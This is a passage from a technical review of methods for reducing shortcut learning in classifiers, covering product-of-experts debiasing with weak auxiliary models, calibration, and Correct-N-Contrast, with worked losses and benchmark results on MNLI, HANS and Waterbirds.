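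The earlier example of 100 sentence pairs with high word overlap, 95 of them entailments, shows why this discourages the shortcut. Suppose the small model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.95 for every pair. If the main model outputs 0.5, the product is 0.95 and the average loss is about 0.20, the lowest possible using overlap alone. If the main model also outputs 0.95, the product rises to 0.997 and the average loss to about 0.30, because the loss on the five minority pairs is much higher. Learning the overlap rule, which lowers the loss under ERM, therefore raises it here. Only a feature that separates the five pairs from the other 95, such as word order, can bring the loss below 0.20.

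The gradient shows how much the main model learns from each example. With two classes, a single logit per model is enough, and for an example of the positive class the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\ln\big(1+e^{-(m+w)}\big),\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial m}=-\frac{1}{1+e^{\,m+w}}$$

The size of the gradient is therefore the probability that the two models together give to the wrong class. The table lists this size at the start of training, when the main model gives both classes equal probability ($m=0$), and the main-model logit that brings the combined probability of the correct class to 0.95.

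| Small model | $w$ | Gradient size at $m=0$ | Main logit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently wrong | −3 | 0.95 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain | 0 | 0.50 | 2.9 |
| Confidently right | 3 | 0.05 | −0.1 |

When the small model is confidently wrong, the main model gets a large gradient, even after it has classified the example correctly. At $m=5$ the gradient is still 0.12, compared with 0.007 under ERM. When the small model is uncertain, training is the same as ERM. When it is confidently right, the main model learns almost nothing from the example.

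When $m+w$ is large, the loss is close to $e^{-w}e^{-m}$, so the small model's logit $w$ acts like a fixed weight of $e^{-w}$ on the example, about 20 for $w=-3$ and 0.05 for $w=3$. Byrd and Lipton found that fixed weights lose their effect in long training. This should also apply to Weak-learn, although three epochs is a short training run.

### Versions with a hand-built first model

Researchers first used products of experts in known-shortcut methods, where they built the auxiliary model by hand. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) tried three such models for language inference. The first uses only the hypothesis, the second adds up word vectors and so ignores word order, and the third uses handcrafted features such as negation and shared words. Their accuracies on MNLI were 52.5%, 66.1% and 65.4%, while always giving the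 most common label would score 35.4%. TinyBERT does only slightly better than the best of them, even though nobody designed it to detect particular shortcuts.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, give a probabilistic reason for multiplying the predictions. Let $x_s$ be the shortcut features of an input and $x_r$ everything else. If the two are independent once the label is known, then

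$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{p(y\mid x_s)\,p(y\mid x_r)}{p(y)}$$

When all classes are equally common, $p(y)$ is constant and drops out. If an auxiliary model supplies $p(y\mid x_s)$, the main model only has to learn $p(y\mid x_r)$, the prediction without the shortcut.

Clark and colleagues also tested what happens when the independence assumption fails. They added two tokens to each MNLI hypothesis. The first, at the start, usually indicated the correct label, and the second, at the end, marked whether the first was reliable. The auxiliary model received only the first token. Where the second token marked the first as unreliable, the main model learned to cancel the auxiliary's prediction, and it still did so when used alone. It gave the class indicated by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, whereas a model that ignored the token would give it 33%. Its accuracy with random tokens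 was 71.9%, compared with 63.2% for ERM and 78.9% for a model trained without the shortcut.

Clark and colleagues' remedy, the learned-mixin, multiplies the auxiliary's log-probabilities by a number that the main model computes for each input. This raised the accuracy to 75.8%. On real datasets, however, the number tended to shrink towards zero, which removes the auxiliary's influence. They added a penalty to prevent this but chose its strength using the test data.

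In another of their tests, the added token almost never matched the correct label, so it ruled out one of the three classes. The auxiliary gave the correct class a probability of about 50% on nearly every example. Reweighting by that probability gave the examples almost equal weights, so it reached only 70.4%, compared with 68.1% for ERM. The product of experts reached 77.3% because it also uses the probabilities of the two wrong classes.

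Weak-learn keeps the product of experts but replaces the hand-built model with TinyBERT. The shortcut no longer has to be described in advance, but TinyBERT is no longer guaranteed to rely only on shortcuts.

### What the small model learns

To find out what TinyBERT relies on, Sanh and colleagues sorted 1,000 MNLI training pairs that it had classified wrongly and with high confidence. It had predicted "contradiction" for 46% of the pairs, and nearly all of these (43% of the total) had a negation in the hypothesis. It had predicted "entailment" for 51%, and most of these (also 43% of the total) had at least five words in common between premise and hypothesis. For example, it predicted entailment for a pair whose premise says that conservatives concede the need for some safety net and whose hypothesis says the same of Democrats.

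Results on HANS confirm the reliance on overlap. TinyBERT gets 99.8% of the entailments right but only 0.4% of the non-entailments, so it answers "entailment" almost every time.

The sorting could only count known shortcuts. Sanh and colleagues noticed at least one more, a tendency to predict "contradiction" when the hypothesis contains negative words such as "dull" or "boring". They also found that the small model's confident errors fall on examples that are hard for models to learn, many of which are mislabeled. In one pair from their list, the premise is a question about what explains the inconsistencies in a book, and the hypothesis is that nothing can explain them. The dataset labels this pair an entailment, which is doubtful, but Weak-learn still pushes the main model hard to fit that label.

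### Results on language inference

The table gives averages over six runs. MNLI-hard consists of the MNLI test examples that a model reading only the hypothesis gets wrong. The mixed loss is a variant that adds some ordinary training.

| Accuracy (%) on | ERM | Weak-learn | Weak-learn, mixed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 81.4 | 83.3 |
| HANS, non-entailment | 26.7 | 56.4 | 41.4 |
| HANS, entailment | 98.1 | 81.1 | 94.5 |
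| HANS, both halves | 62.4 | 68.8 | 67.9 |
| MNLI-hard | 77.0 | 76.5 | 77.6 |

Weak-learn more than doubles accuracy on the minority half of HANS, but it loses 17.0 points on the majority half and 3.2 on MNLI. Part of the gain comes from answering "entailment" less often. However, randomly switching enough "entailment" answers to lose 17 points on the majority half would gain only about 13 on the minority half. Weak-learn gains 29.7, so it distinguishes entailment from non-entailment on HANS better than ERM does. Its largest loss on the majority half is on pairs whose hypothesis rearranges words from the premise, where accuracy falls from 99.5% to 71.9%.

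Minimax had a better balance in its own experiments, gaining 22.1 points on non-entailments and losing 3.7 on entailments. The comparison is rough because the training lengths differ, though the main model is the same. Weak-learn's results also vary between runs, with a standard deviation of about 6 points on non-entailments and 8 on entailments.

Weak-learn did not raise accuracy on MNLI-hard, and the gap between MNLI and MNLI-hard narrowed only because MNLI accuracy fell. This is disappointing because negation in the hypothesis accounts for almost half of TinyBERT's confident errors, so the main model should have relied less on negation and done better where the hypothesis alone is misleading.

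### The mixed loss

The mixed loss adds the main model's own cross-entropy to the product-of-experts loss, with a weight of 0.3:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mixed}}=-\ln p_e(y)-0.3\,\ln p_m(y)$$

Every example now contributes to training. In the binary case with $m=0$, the gradient rises from 0.05 to 0.20 where the small model is confidently right and from 0.95 to 1.10 where it is confidently wrong, so the ratio of the second to the first falls from about 20 to under 6. This restores most of the lost accuracy on MNLI but loses half the gain on HANS non-entailments.

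Sanh and colleagues ran the same comparison on FEVER and SQuAD. AddSent and AddOneSent are versions of SQuAD with misleading sentences added. The SQuAD results are F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the predicted and correct answers.

| Test | ERM | Weak-learn | Weak-learn, mixed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 85.6 | 82.0 | 85.3 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 55.1 | 60.0 | 57.9 |
| SQuAD | 88.7 | 83.1 | 86.5 |
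| AddSent | 54.0 | 54.9 | 56.8 |
| AddOneSent | 58.8 | 58.4 | 61.0 |

FEVER shows the same trade-off as MNLI. Accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric rises by 4.8 points but stays well below the 66.2% that a known-shortcut method reached with an auxiliary model given only the claim. On SQuAD, the pure product loses 5.6 points on the ordinary test and gains almost nothing on the misleading passages, while the mixed loss does better on all three test sets. Sanh and colleagues suggest that the small model learns more useful information in this task, so training the main model to avoid all of it does harm.

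Transfer to other datasets was uneven too. Trained on SNLI, the pure product gained 4.4 points on SciTail and 4.6 on the set about semantic roles, but lost 6.1 on a diagnostic set from the GLUE benchmark and 3.1 on the hard part of SNLI. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method transfers, because Sanh and colleagues selected models on development data from each target dataset.

### An artificial shortcut

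Like Korakakis and Vlachos, Sanh and colleagues put a label in front of each MNLI hypothesis, using 20,000 training pairs. This prefix was correct with a set probability and wrong otherwise. At a probability of 0.9, TinyBERT's test accuracy fell to 0%, so it was following the prefix almost exclusively. (They describe the test prefixes as random, but a model that follows random prefixes would score about 33%. A score of 0% implies prefixes that are always wrong.)

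As the probability of a correct prefix rose from 0.6 towards 1, the main model trained by Weak-learn lost accuracy more slowly than one trained by ERM, but it also failed near 1. At 0.9, about 2,000 pairs have a misleading prefix, but at 0.99 only 200 do, too few to teach the main model the task. Weak-learn can raise the influence of minority examples, but it needs a reasonable number of them.

### How weak the small model has to be

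Sanh and colleagues varied the size of the small model from 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters. As it grew, the main model's accuracy on HANS non-entailments rose, while its accuracy on MNLI fell slightly at first and then steeply. With the largest small model, the main model scored 97% on HANS non-entailments, 3% on HANS entailments and 28% on MNLI. The two HANS scores average 50%, the same as always answering "not entailment", and the MNLI score is below the 33% expected from guessing among three classes.

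The reason is that training optimizes the combined prediction and not the main model's own. A result stated by Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, makes this precise. With enough data and a flexible main model, the product matches the true label probabilities, so the main model converges to

$$p_m(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_w(y\mid x)}$$

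Suppose the correct label for an input is "entailment" with probability 0.9, and the only other label is "not entailment". If the auxiliary model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.5, the main model has to supply the whole prediction and learns 0.9. If the auxiliary gives 0.9, the main model has nothing left to learn and ends up at 0.5. If the auxiliary gives 0.99, the main model has to lower the product and learns about 0.08, so it predicts the wrong label.

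A larger auxiliary learns much of the actual task, so the main model learns to correct the auxiliary instead of learning the task itself. These corrections are useless without the auxiliary. Sanh and colleagues offer an explanation consistent with this. A stronger auxiliary is confidently right on more examples, which then contribute almost no gradient, and the few remaining confident errors dominate the training.

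Overfitting probably made matters worse. The auxiliary predicts on the same examples it was trained on, and a larger network can fit these much better than new ones. Clark and colleagues warn about this risk but consider it minor for their own auxiliaries, which are very simple.

### A large model trained on little data

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) independently developed a similar method in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*. Their auxiliary model has the same architecture as the main model, but they restrict its data instead of its size. For MNLI, they train BERT-base for three epochs on 2,000 random examples. This model then makes predictions for the remaining training examples, whose labels it can't have memorized because it hasn't seen them.

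The idea relies on BERT learning simple shortcuts early. Utama and colleagues inserted a token that usually indicated the correct label into 30% of the MNLI examples. Early in training, the model scored 100% on examples where the token indicated the right label and close to 0% where it indicated the wrong one. A model stopped at this point had too little confidence in its predictions to serve as an auxiliary, so they instead trained a model on a small sample for several epochs. They chose the sample size and number of epochs using only training data, aiming for 60% to 70% accuracy on unseen examples and confidence above 0.9 in more than 90% of predictions.

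Utama and colleagues combined this auxiliary with several ways of training the main model, including the product of experts. The product of experts raised accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 68.5% but lowered accuracy on MNLI from 84.5% to 80.7%, almost the same figures as for Weak-learn. A hand-built auxiliary that used overlap features reached 67.9% on HANS.

The Weak-learn experiments also include separate results for the two classes in PAWS, which the Minimax experiments lack. The main model's F1 score rose from 17.6 to 69.4 for pairs that are not paraphrases, which are the minority examples, but fell from 48.7 to 44.1 for paraphrases. On ordinary QQP data, its score for paraphrases fell from 87.9 to 77.4.

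To limit such losses, Utama and colleagues gradually weaken the auxiliary by raising its probabilities to a power $\alpha$ and rescaling them, with $\alpha$ falling from 1 to 0.8 during training. This raised MNLI accuracy to 81.9% but lowered HANS accuracy to 66.8%. At $\alpha=0$ the auxiliary's probabilities are all equal and the loss equals the ERM loss. When they lowered $\alpha$ to 0 in a test on QQP, the main model ended up performing as it does after ordinary training, so it can still pick up the shortcut late in training.

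Each random sample of 2,000 examples might give a different auxiliary model. Over ten samples, the auxiliaries' accuracy on MNLI stayed between 61% and 65%. They scored 79% to 85% on examples that a simple overlap model gets right and 56% to 59% on those it gets wrong. One run failed to learn anything, which is easy to detect from its accuracy of 33%.

### Do frozen auxiliaries waste useful examples?

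Both methods reduce the influence of every example that the auxiliary model gets right with confidence. This is justified if the main model would use the same shortcut on those examples. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) tested that assumption for TinyBERT and BERT-base in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*. They took the examples that both models classified correctly, removed one word at a time, and measured how much each removal changed each model's score for the correct label. They counted an example as handled differently if different words mattered to the two models. Two annotators checked this measure on a sample and largely agreed with it.

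The models differed on 32% of these examples in MNLI and on nearly half in FEVER. In one MNLI pair, TinyBERT based its answer of "contradiction" mostly on the word "never", while BERT-base also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis. Reducing the influence of such an example removes useful training data, which may explain part of the loss on ordinary test sets. But as Amirkhani and Pilehvar point out, using different words doesn't prove that BERT-base solved the task properly. It may have used another shortcut.

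The mixed loss and the weakening of the auxiliary both answer this objection crudely, since they restore some influence to all examples, including those on which the main model does follow the shortcut. Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, decide example by example. They compute a similarity $\rho$ between 0 and 1 from the importance of each word to the two models, and use

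$$\mathcal{L}=\rho\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PoE}}+\alpha(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PoE}}$ is the product-of-experts loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ the main model's own cross-entropy and $\alpha$ a constant. (They also adjust $\rho$ slightly according to the loss.) Where the two models rely on the same words, the auxiliary has its full effect. Where they rely on different ones, training is close to ERM.

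With TinyBERT as the auxiliary, this method scored 82.8% on MNLI and 68.1% on HANS. When Modarressi and colleagues reran Weak-learn, the pure product scored 81.1% and 68.0%, and the mixed loss 83.3% and 66.6%. Their method thus recovers about 1.7 points on MNLI compared with the pure product, without losing accuracy on HANS. They report a larger improvement on FEVER-Symmetric, to 67.0%, but the auxiliary there was given only the claim, which makes theirs a known-shortcut method.

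### Overconfident auxiliaries

The formula for the main model's optimum also shows why the auxiliary's confidence matters. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the predictions it gives a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Under the same independence assumption as Clark and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues prove that once the auxiliary's calibration error exceeds a threshold, further increases make the main model agree less often with the prediction from shortcut-free features. Overconfidence also lowers in-distribution accuracy. With two classes, the main model predicts the less likely label exactly when the auxiliary gives the likelier label a probability higher than its true probability.

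This conflicts with the advice of Utama and colleagues, who want an overconfident auxiliary model that is right 60% to 70% of the time but nearly always more than 90% confident. Xiong and colleagues built a similar model and calibrated it before training the main model. The simpler of their two methods divides all logits by a constant fitted to the data, and the other fits a more flexible correction. The flexible method reduced the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies from 7.41 to 1.45 percentage points. With a product of experts, the main model's accuracy then rose from 80.7% to 82.3% on MNLI and from 69.0% to 70.7% on HANS.

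The gain on HANS is within the variation between runs, but most of the other combinations that Xiong and colleagues tried for unknown shortcuts also improved. The learned-mixin did not, and their proof doesn't cover it. Results on images were inconsistent. Xiong and colleagues suggest that image classes are less open to dispute than those in language inference, so errors in the auxiliary's confidence do less harm.

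Calibration still requires a separate auxiliary model. Korakakis and colleagues object that such models add computation and settings to tune, although their own method also uses TinyBERT to find minority examples. Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, avoid the separate model by deriving the auxiliary from the main model's shallow layers and training both at once. On data where shortcuts fail, they report competitive results on three language tasks and clearly better results than earlier methods on two of them.

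## Correct-N-Contrast: pulling together examples of one class that ERM predicts differently

Minimax and Weak-learn change how much each training example counts. Correct-N-Contrast (CNC) also acts directly on the features a model computes. A neural network classifier has an encoder, which turns an input into a vector of features, and a final linear layer, which turns that vector into a score for each class. An ERM encoder that has learned the background shortcut gives a cow on grass and a cow on sand quite different vectors. CNC trains the encoder to give them similar vectors, so the final layer has less basis for scoring them differently.

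Correct-N-Contrast requires pairs of examples that share a class but differ in the shortcut. Without group labels to identify these pairs, it uses the predictions of an ERM model.

### Stage one: an ERM model labels the shortcut

An ERM model trained to separate cows from camels mostly separates grass from sand. Its prediction therefore works as a rough label for the background, with "cow" standing for grass and "camel" for sand. This fails if the model memorizes its training data, because it then also predicts "cow" for a cow on sand. To prevent memorization, Zhang and colleagues use strong weight decay on the image datasets Waterbirds and CelebA, and stop training after two epochs on CivilComments.

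They also tried using clusters in place of the model's predictions. They compressed the encoder's output to two dimensions, divided the training examples into as many clusters as there are classes, and matched clusters to classes so as to maximize training accuracy. On Waterbirds, the clusters followed the true backgrounds more closely than the predictions did. The final model's worst-group accuracy was also as good or better with clusters, so all the main results use them. Below, an example's prediction means the class matched to its cluster.

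The stage-one model identified the background on Waterbirds with 94.7% accuracy and gender on CelebA with 84.0%. But the true class matches the background in 95% of the Waterbirds training images, so a model that had memorized every label would score about 95% on those images and provide no usable pairs. CNC depends on the model getting the minority examples wrong, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of that.

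### Stage two: anchors, positives and negatives

Stage two trains a new model with the same architecture. It compares one training example, the anchor, with two sets of other examples: positives, which have the anchor's class but a different stage-one prediction, and negatives, which have a different class but the same stage-one prediction.

| Role | Example | Class | Stage-one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
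| Anchor | cow on grass | cow | cow |
| Positive | cow on sand | cow | camel |
| Negative | camel on grass | camel | cow |

Training makes the anchor's features more similar to those of the positives and less similar to those of the negatives. The anchor shares only the animal with each positive and only the background with each negative, so an encoder that relies on the background does badly in both comparisons. A camel on sand would be a poor negative for this anchor, because the encoder could tell the two apart by background alone.

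Each batch also contains the reverse comparison, with a cow on sand as the anchor, cows on grass as the positives and camels on sand as the negatives. On Waterbirds, a batch has 17 images of each of the four kinds, 68 in total. With two classes, every batch is therefore balanced across the four inferred groups, however rare some are in the training data.

### The supervised contrastive loss

Let $z$ be the anchor's feature vector, scaled to length 1, and let $z_m^+$ and $z_n^-$ be the scaled vectors of its $M$ positives and $N$ negatives. The product $z^\top z'$ of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The loss for one anchor is

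$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln\frac{\exp(z^\top z_m^+/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{M}\exp(z^\top z_k^+/\tau)+\sum_{n=1}^{N}\exp(z^\top z_n^-/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant that sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. Zhang and colleagues use 0.05 or 0.1.

With one positive and one negative, the loss simplifies to $\ln\big(1+e^{(s^--s^+)/\tau}\big)$, where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the anchor's similarities to the positive and the negative. Suppose the encoder still follows the background, so the cow on grass has a similarity of 0.2 to the cow on sand and 0.8 to the camel on grass. At $\tau=0.1$ the loss is $\ln(1+e^{6})$, or about 6.0. If the two similarities are swapped, it is $\ln(1+e^{-6})$, or about 0.002. At $\tau=1$ the two losses are 1.04 and 0.44, a much weaker signal.

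At $\tau=0.1$, the gradient with respect to $s^+$ has a magnitude of about 10 in the bad case and 0.02 in the good one, so the comparisons the encoder still gets wrong dominate training. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), which introduced this loss, notes that this property makes a separate search for hard examples unnecessary, but CNC still selects hard examples through its choice of pairs.

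A contrastive loss can be extended to several positives by averaging the logarithms over the positives, as above, or by averaging inside the logarithm. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* found the first method clearly more accurate, and CNC uses it. Because the positives also appear in each other's denominators, the loss with $M$ positives can't fall below $\ln M$, which is about 2.8 for $M = 17$. It comes close to this value only if the anchor is equally similar to all the positives and much less similar to every negative.

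The contrastive loss trains only the encoder. CNC adds the ordinary cross-entropy over all examples in the batch, which trains the encoder and the final layer together:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}}$$

The main experiments all use $\lambda=0.75$.

### Alignment loss and the theorem

Zhang and colleagues measure how far apart an encoder places two groups of the same class. For groups $g=(y,a)$ and $g'=(y,a')$ with $n_g$ and $n_{g'}$ training examples, the alignment loss is the average distance between their feature vectors over all pairs:

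$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{align}}(g,g')=\frac{1}{n_g\,n_{g'}}\sum_{x\in g}\ \sum_{x'\in g'}\big\|f_{\text{enc}}(x)-f_{\text{enc}}(x')\big\|_2$$

The alignment loss of a class, $\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{align}}(y)$, is the largest alignment loss between any two of its groups. In an early experiment with colored digits, the ERM model's alignment loss rose and its worst-group accuracy fell as color was made a more reliable shortcut.

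Theorem 3.1 connects the two quantities. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wg}}(y)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}(y)\ \le\ B\,C_1\,\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{align}}(y)+\max_{g\in\mathcal{G}_y}C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(|\mathcal{G}_y|/\delta)}{n_g}}$$

The left side is the gap between the loss of the worst group in class $y$ and the average loss of that class, both on new data. The terms on the right are as follows:

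- $B$ is an upper limit on the norm of the final layer's weight matrix, that is, on how much this layer can stretch distances between feature vectors.
- $C_1$ limits how fast the loss changes as the final layer's output changes.
- $C_2$ is an upper limit on the loss of any example.
- $\mathcal{G}_y$ is the set of groups in class $y$, and $|\mathcal{G}_y|$ is their number.
- $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, so the square root is largest for the smallest group.

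The proof pairs every example of one group with every example of the other. The two examples in a pair have the same label, so their losses can differ only if their features differ, and by at most $BC_1$ times the distance between those features. Averaging over all pairs gives the first term. The second term accounts for the difference between the training examples and the population they come from.

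### What the bound leaves open

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that computing the alignment loss requires the true groups. CNC brings together examples from inferred groups, and the theorem doesn't cover errors in inferring them. The contrastive loss also uses vectors scaled to length 1, whereas the theorem is about the unscaled vectors that enter the final layer. CNC can therefore make two groups' vectors point in the same direction without making them equally long.

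The second term is large for small groups. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images. With two groups in the class and $\delta=0.05$, the square root is 0.73, so this term alone is 0.73 times the largest possible loss. The gap can't exceed the largest possible loss anyway, so the theorem guarantees very little for this group. For the 1,387 blond men in CelebA, the square root is 0.15, which is more useful.

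The proof also applies a standard inequality for averages of independent samples, which assumes that the model was chosen without reference to those samples, but a trained model has been fitted to them. If the model has memorized its minority examples, its training loss on them can be far below its loss on new minority examples, as in the CelebA experiments of Sagawa and colleagues.

A small gap between groups doesn't guarantee a low error. An encoder that maps every input to the same point has zero alignment loss and no gap, but it can't tell the classes apart. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a corollary that bounds the worst-group loss itself. The bound includes the average loss divided by the share of the rarest class. Waterbirds make up about 23% of the Waterbirds dataset, so this term is more than four times the average loss.

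They also tested a version of stage two that directly minimizes the distance between anchors and positives, without using negatives. The table lists results as Waterbirds / CelebA.

| Stage-two objective | Alignment loss | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | 0.60 / 0.30 | 88.5 / 88.8 | 90.9 / 89.9 |
| Distance only | 0.22 / 0.26 | 82.3 / 82.3 | 88.9 / 85.9 |

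The original table lists the two accuracies in the second row in the opposite order. That can't be right, because an average over groups is never lower than the accuracy of the worst group. Zhang and colleagues probably swapped them, since they write that the contrastive loss gives better worst-group and average accuracy.

On this reading, minimizing the distance cut the alignment loss on Waterbirds by almost two thirds but lowered worst-group accuracy by 6.2 points. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy grew from 2.4 points to 6.6. A low alignment loss is therefore not enough, which is consistent with the theorem because it only limits how large the gap can be. The negatives evidently keep the classes apart while the positives bring the groups together.

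### Results on four datasets

The experiments cover Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and a version of Colored MNIST that Zhang and colleagues call CMNIST\*. CMNIST\* has handwritten digits in five classes (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on), each with its own color. In the training set, 99.5% of the images have the color of their class, so the minority is only about 240 of 48,000 images. In the test set, the colors are random.

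The comparison includes five other methods that train without group labels. LfF gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model misclassifies. GEORGE clusters an ERM model's features and runs GroupDRO on the clusters. EIIL looks for the grouping on which an ERM model is least consistent, then usually runs GroupDRO on those groups. PGI uses the same grouping but makes the predicted probabilities similar across groups. CIM alters the input images to remove irrelevant features.

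| Worst-group accuracy (%) | CMNIST\* | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0 | 62.6 | 47.7 | 58.6 |
| LfF | 0.0 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 58.8 |
| GEORGE | 76.4 | 76.2 | 54.9 | – |
| PGI | 73.5 | 79.5 | 85.3 | – |
| CIM | 0.0 | 77.2 | 83.6 | – |
| EIIL | 72.8 | 77.2 | 81.7 | 67.0 |
| JTT | 74.5 | 83.8 | 81.5 | 69.3 |
| CNC | 77.4 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 68.9 |
| GroupDRO | 78.5 | 89.9 | 88.9 | 69.8 |

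Averaged over the four datasets, CNC is 3.6 points above JTT, the next best method with results on all four, and 0.9 points below GroupDRO. CNC closes 99% of the gap between ERM and GroupDRO on CMNIST\*, 95% on Waterbirds, almost 100% on CelebA and 92% on CivilComments. JTT closes 95%, 78%, 82% and 96% on the same datasets, so CNC's advantage over JTT comes mainly from Waterbirds and CelebA. CNC's one-point lead over GEORGE on CMNIST\* is well within the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about 3 points).

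The largest gain that Zhang and colleagues claim for CNC is 7.7 points on CelebA, from JTT's 81.1% to 88.8%. But their results table gives JTT 81.5%, which makes the gain 7.3 points. PGI reaches 85.3% on this dataset, so CNC leads the best other method that trains without group labels by only 3.5 points.

Average accuracy shows what the gains cost.

| Average accuracy (%) | CMNIST\* | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
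|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 20.1 | 97.3 | 94.9 | 92.1 |
| JTT | 90.2 | 89.3 | 88.1 | 91.1 |
| CNC | 90.9 | 90.9 | 89.9 | 81.7 |
| GroupDRO | 90.6 | 92.0 | 93.9 | 89.0 |

On CelebA, CNC matches GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy, but its average accuracy is 4.0 points lower. On CivilComments, CNC's average accuracy is 10.4 points below ERM's, while JTT's is only 1.0 point below ERM's and its worst-group accuracy is slightly better than CNC's. The CivilComments result is also uncertain because Zhang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.1 but write that they ran CNC only once on this dataset. In later tests by Korakakis and colleagues, CNC scored 70.1% on the minority groups of CivilComments and GroupDRO scored 69.5%.

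### How much comes from balanced batches?

CNC's batches contain a far higher proportion of minority examples than the training data, and the cross-entropy loss is computed on every example in them. Part of the gain could therefore come from reweighting, as in JTT, rather than from the contrastive loss.

The PGI experiments suggest that batch composition matters a lot. With ordinary random batches, PGI's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 51.0%, lower than ERM's. Zhang and colleagues then built PGI's batches the way CNC does, using the groups that PGI infers. The 79.5% in the table presumably comes from this version. If so, changing the batches raised worst-group accuracy by 28.5 points. CNC is still 9.0 points higher, but it also infers the groups differently, so the contrastive loss may not account for the whole gap.

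A run with $\lambda=0$ would show how much the batches contribute on their own, since it would keep them and drop the contrastive loss. The published tests start at $\lambda=0.2$. On CMNIST\*, worst-group accuracy was 70.4% at that setting, rose to 77.4% at $\lambda=0.8$ and fell to 75.8% at $\lambda=0.9$. Giving the contrastive loss more weight helps, but most of the improvement over ERM's 0.0% is already present at the lowest setting tested.

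On CivilComments, balanced batches may explain the whole gain. They contain equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, and class balancing alone did about as well in *WILDS*.

### Errors in the inferred groups

Zhang and colleagues also gave CNC the true shortcut labels in place of the stage-one predictions, which makes it a method that uses group labels. Its worst-group accuracy was 80.6% on CMNIST\*, 90.1% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on CelebA, on average 0.9 points above GroupDRO. The lead is 0.2 points on Waterbirds, 0.3 on CelebA and 2.1 on CMNIST\*, where it is smaller than the standard deviation of either method (2.8 for CNC and 4.5 for GroupDRO). CNC with true labels is therefore about as good as GroupDRO.

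In the same results, the errors of stage one had little effect on worst-group accuracy. Inferring the groups lowered it by 3.2 points on CMNIST\*, 1.6 on Waterbirds and only 0.4 on CelebA, even though stage one got the gender wrong in 16% of cases.

Correct-N-Contrast reports a controlled test on CMNIST\* that started with the true colors and replaced each color label at random with probability $p$. JTT received the same labels.

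| Worst-group accuracy (%) | $p=0$ | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 78.4 | 70.2 | 53.8 | 43.6 |
| CNC | 80.6 | 76.5 | 61.3 | 53.2 |

Both methods lose a lot, though CNC loses somewhat less. The loss at $p=0.01$ makes sense given how small the minority is. If the random labels are spread evenly over the five colors, four out of five replacements are wrong, so about 0.8% of the majority images look like minority ones. The real minority is about 0.5% of the data, so the images mistaken for minority ones already outnumber the real ones.

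CNC is probably less affected by these errors than JTT because a mistaken positive does little harm. If CNC treats two images of the digit 3 as different colors when they are the same color, it still pulls together two images of one class. JTT gives extra weight to the mislabeled majority images, which strengthens the shortcut.

### Which comparisons matter

Another test varied how positives and negatives are chosen. One version takes negatives from other classes, whatever their prediction, and a second chooses negatives by prediction alone. The last ignores predictions and chooses both positives and negatives by class, as in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*.

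| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| CNC | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| Negatives by class only | 82.2 | 79.2 |
| Negatives by prediction only | 86.1 | 75.0 |
| Positives and negatives by class only | 62.3 | 61.5 |

Without the stage-one predictions, the contrastive loss is no better than ERM on Waterbirds. Most same-class pairs then share a background and most different-class pairs don't, so the encoder can lower the loss by using the background as a shortcut. Choosing negatives by class alone only partly fixes this, and choosing them by prediction alone makes training push the anchor away from some examples of its own class.

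Zhang and colleagues estimated the mutual information between each encoder's features and the background, which is zero if the features contain no information about the background. On Waterbirds it was 0.002 for CNC and 0.48 for the version that ignores the predictions. It was 0.33 for the version that minimized distance directly, yet that version beat ERM on the worst group by about 20 points. So a model can do fairly well on the worst group even when its features carry information about the shortcut.

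Several smaller design choices also mattered on Waterbirds. Many contrastive methods compute the loss on the output of an extra network after the encoder, which lets the encoder keep information that the loss would otherwise remove. In CNC that information includes the shortcut, and adding such a network lowered worst-group accuracy to 82.4%. Leaving out the reverse comparison, in which anchor and positive swap roles, lowered it to 85.2%. Training the encoder with the contrastive loss first and then fitting only the final layer gave 84.0%. When ordinary training then updated the encoder as well, the gap between worst-group and average accuracy became large again, much like ERM's.

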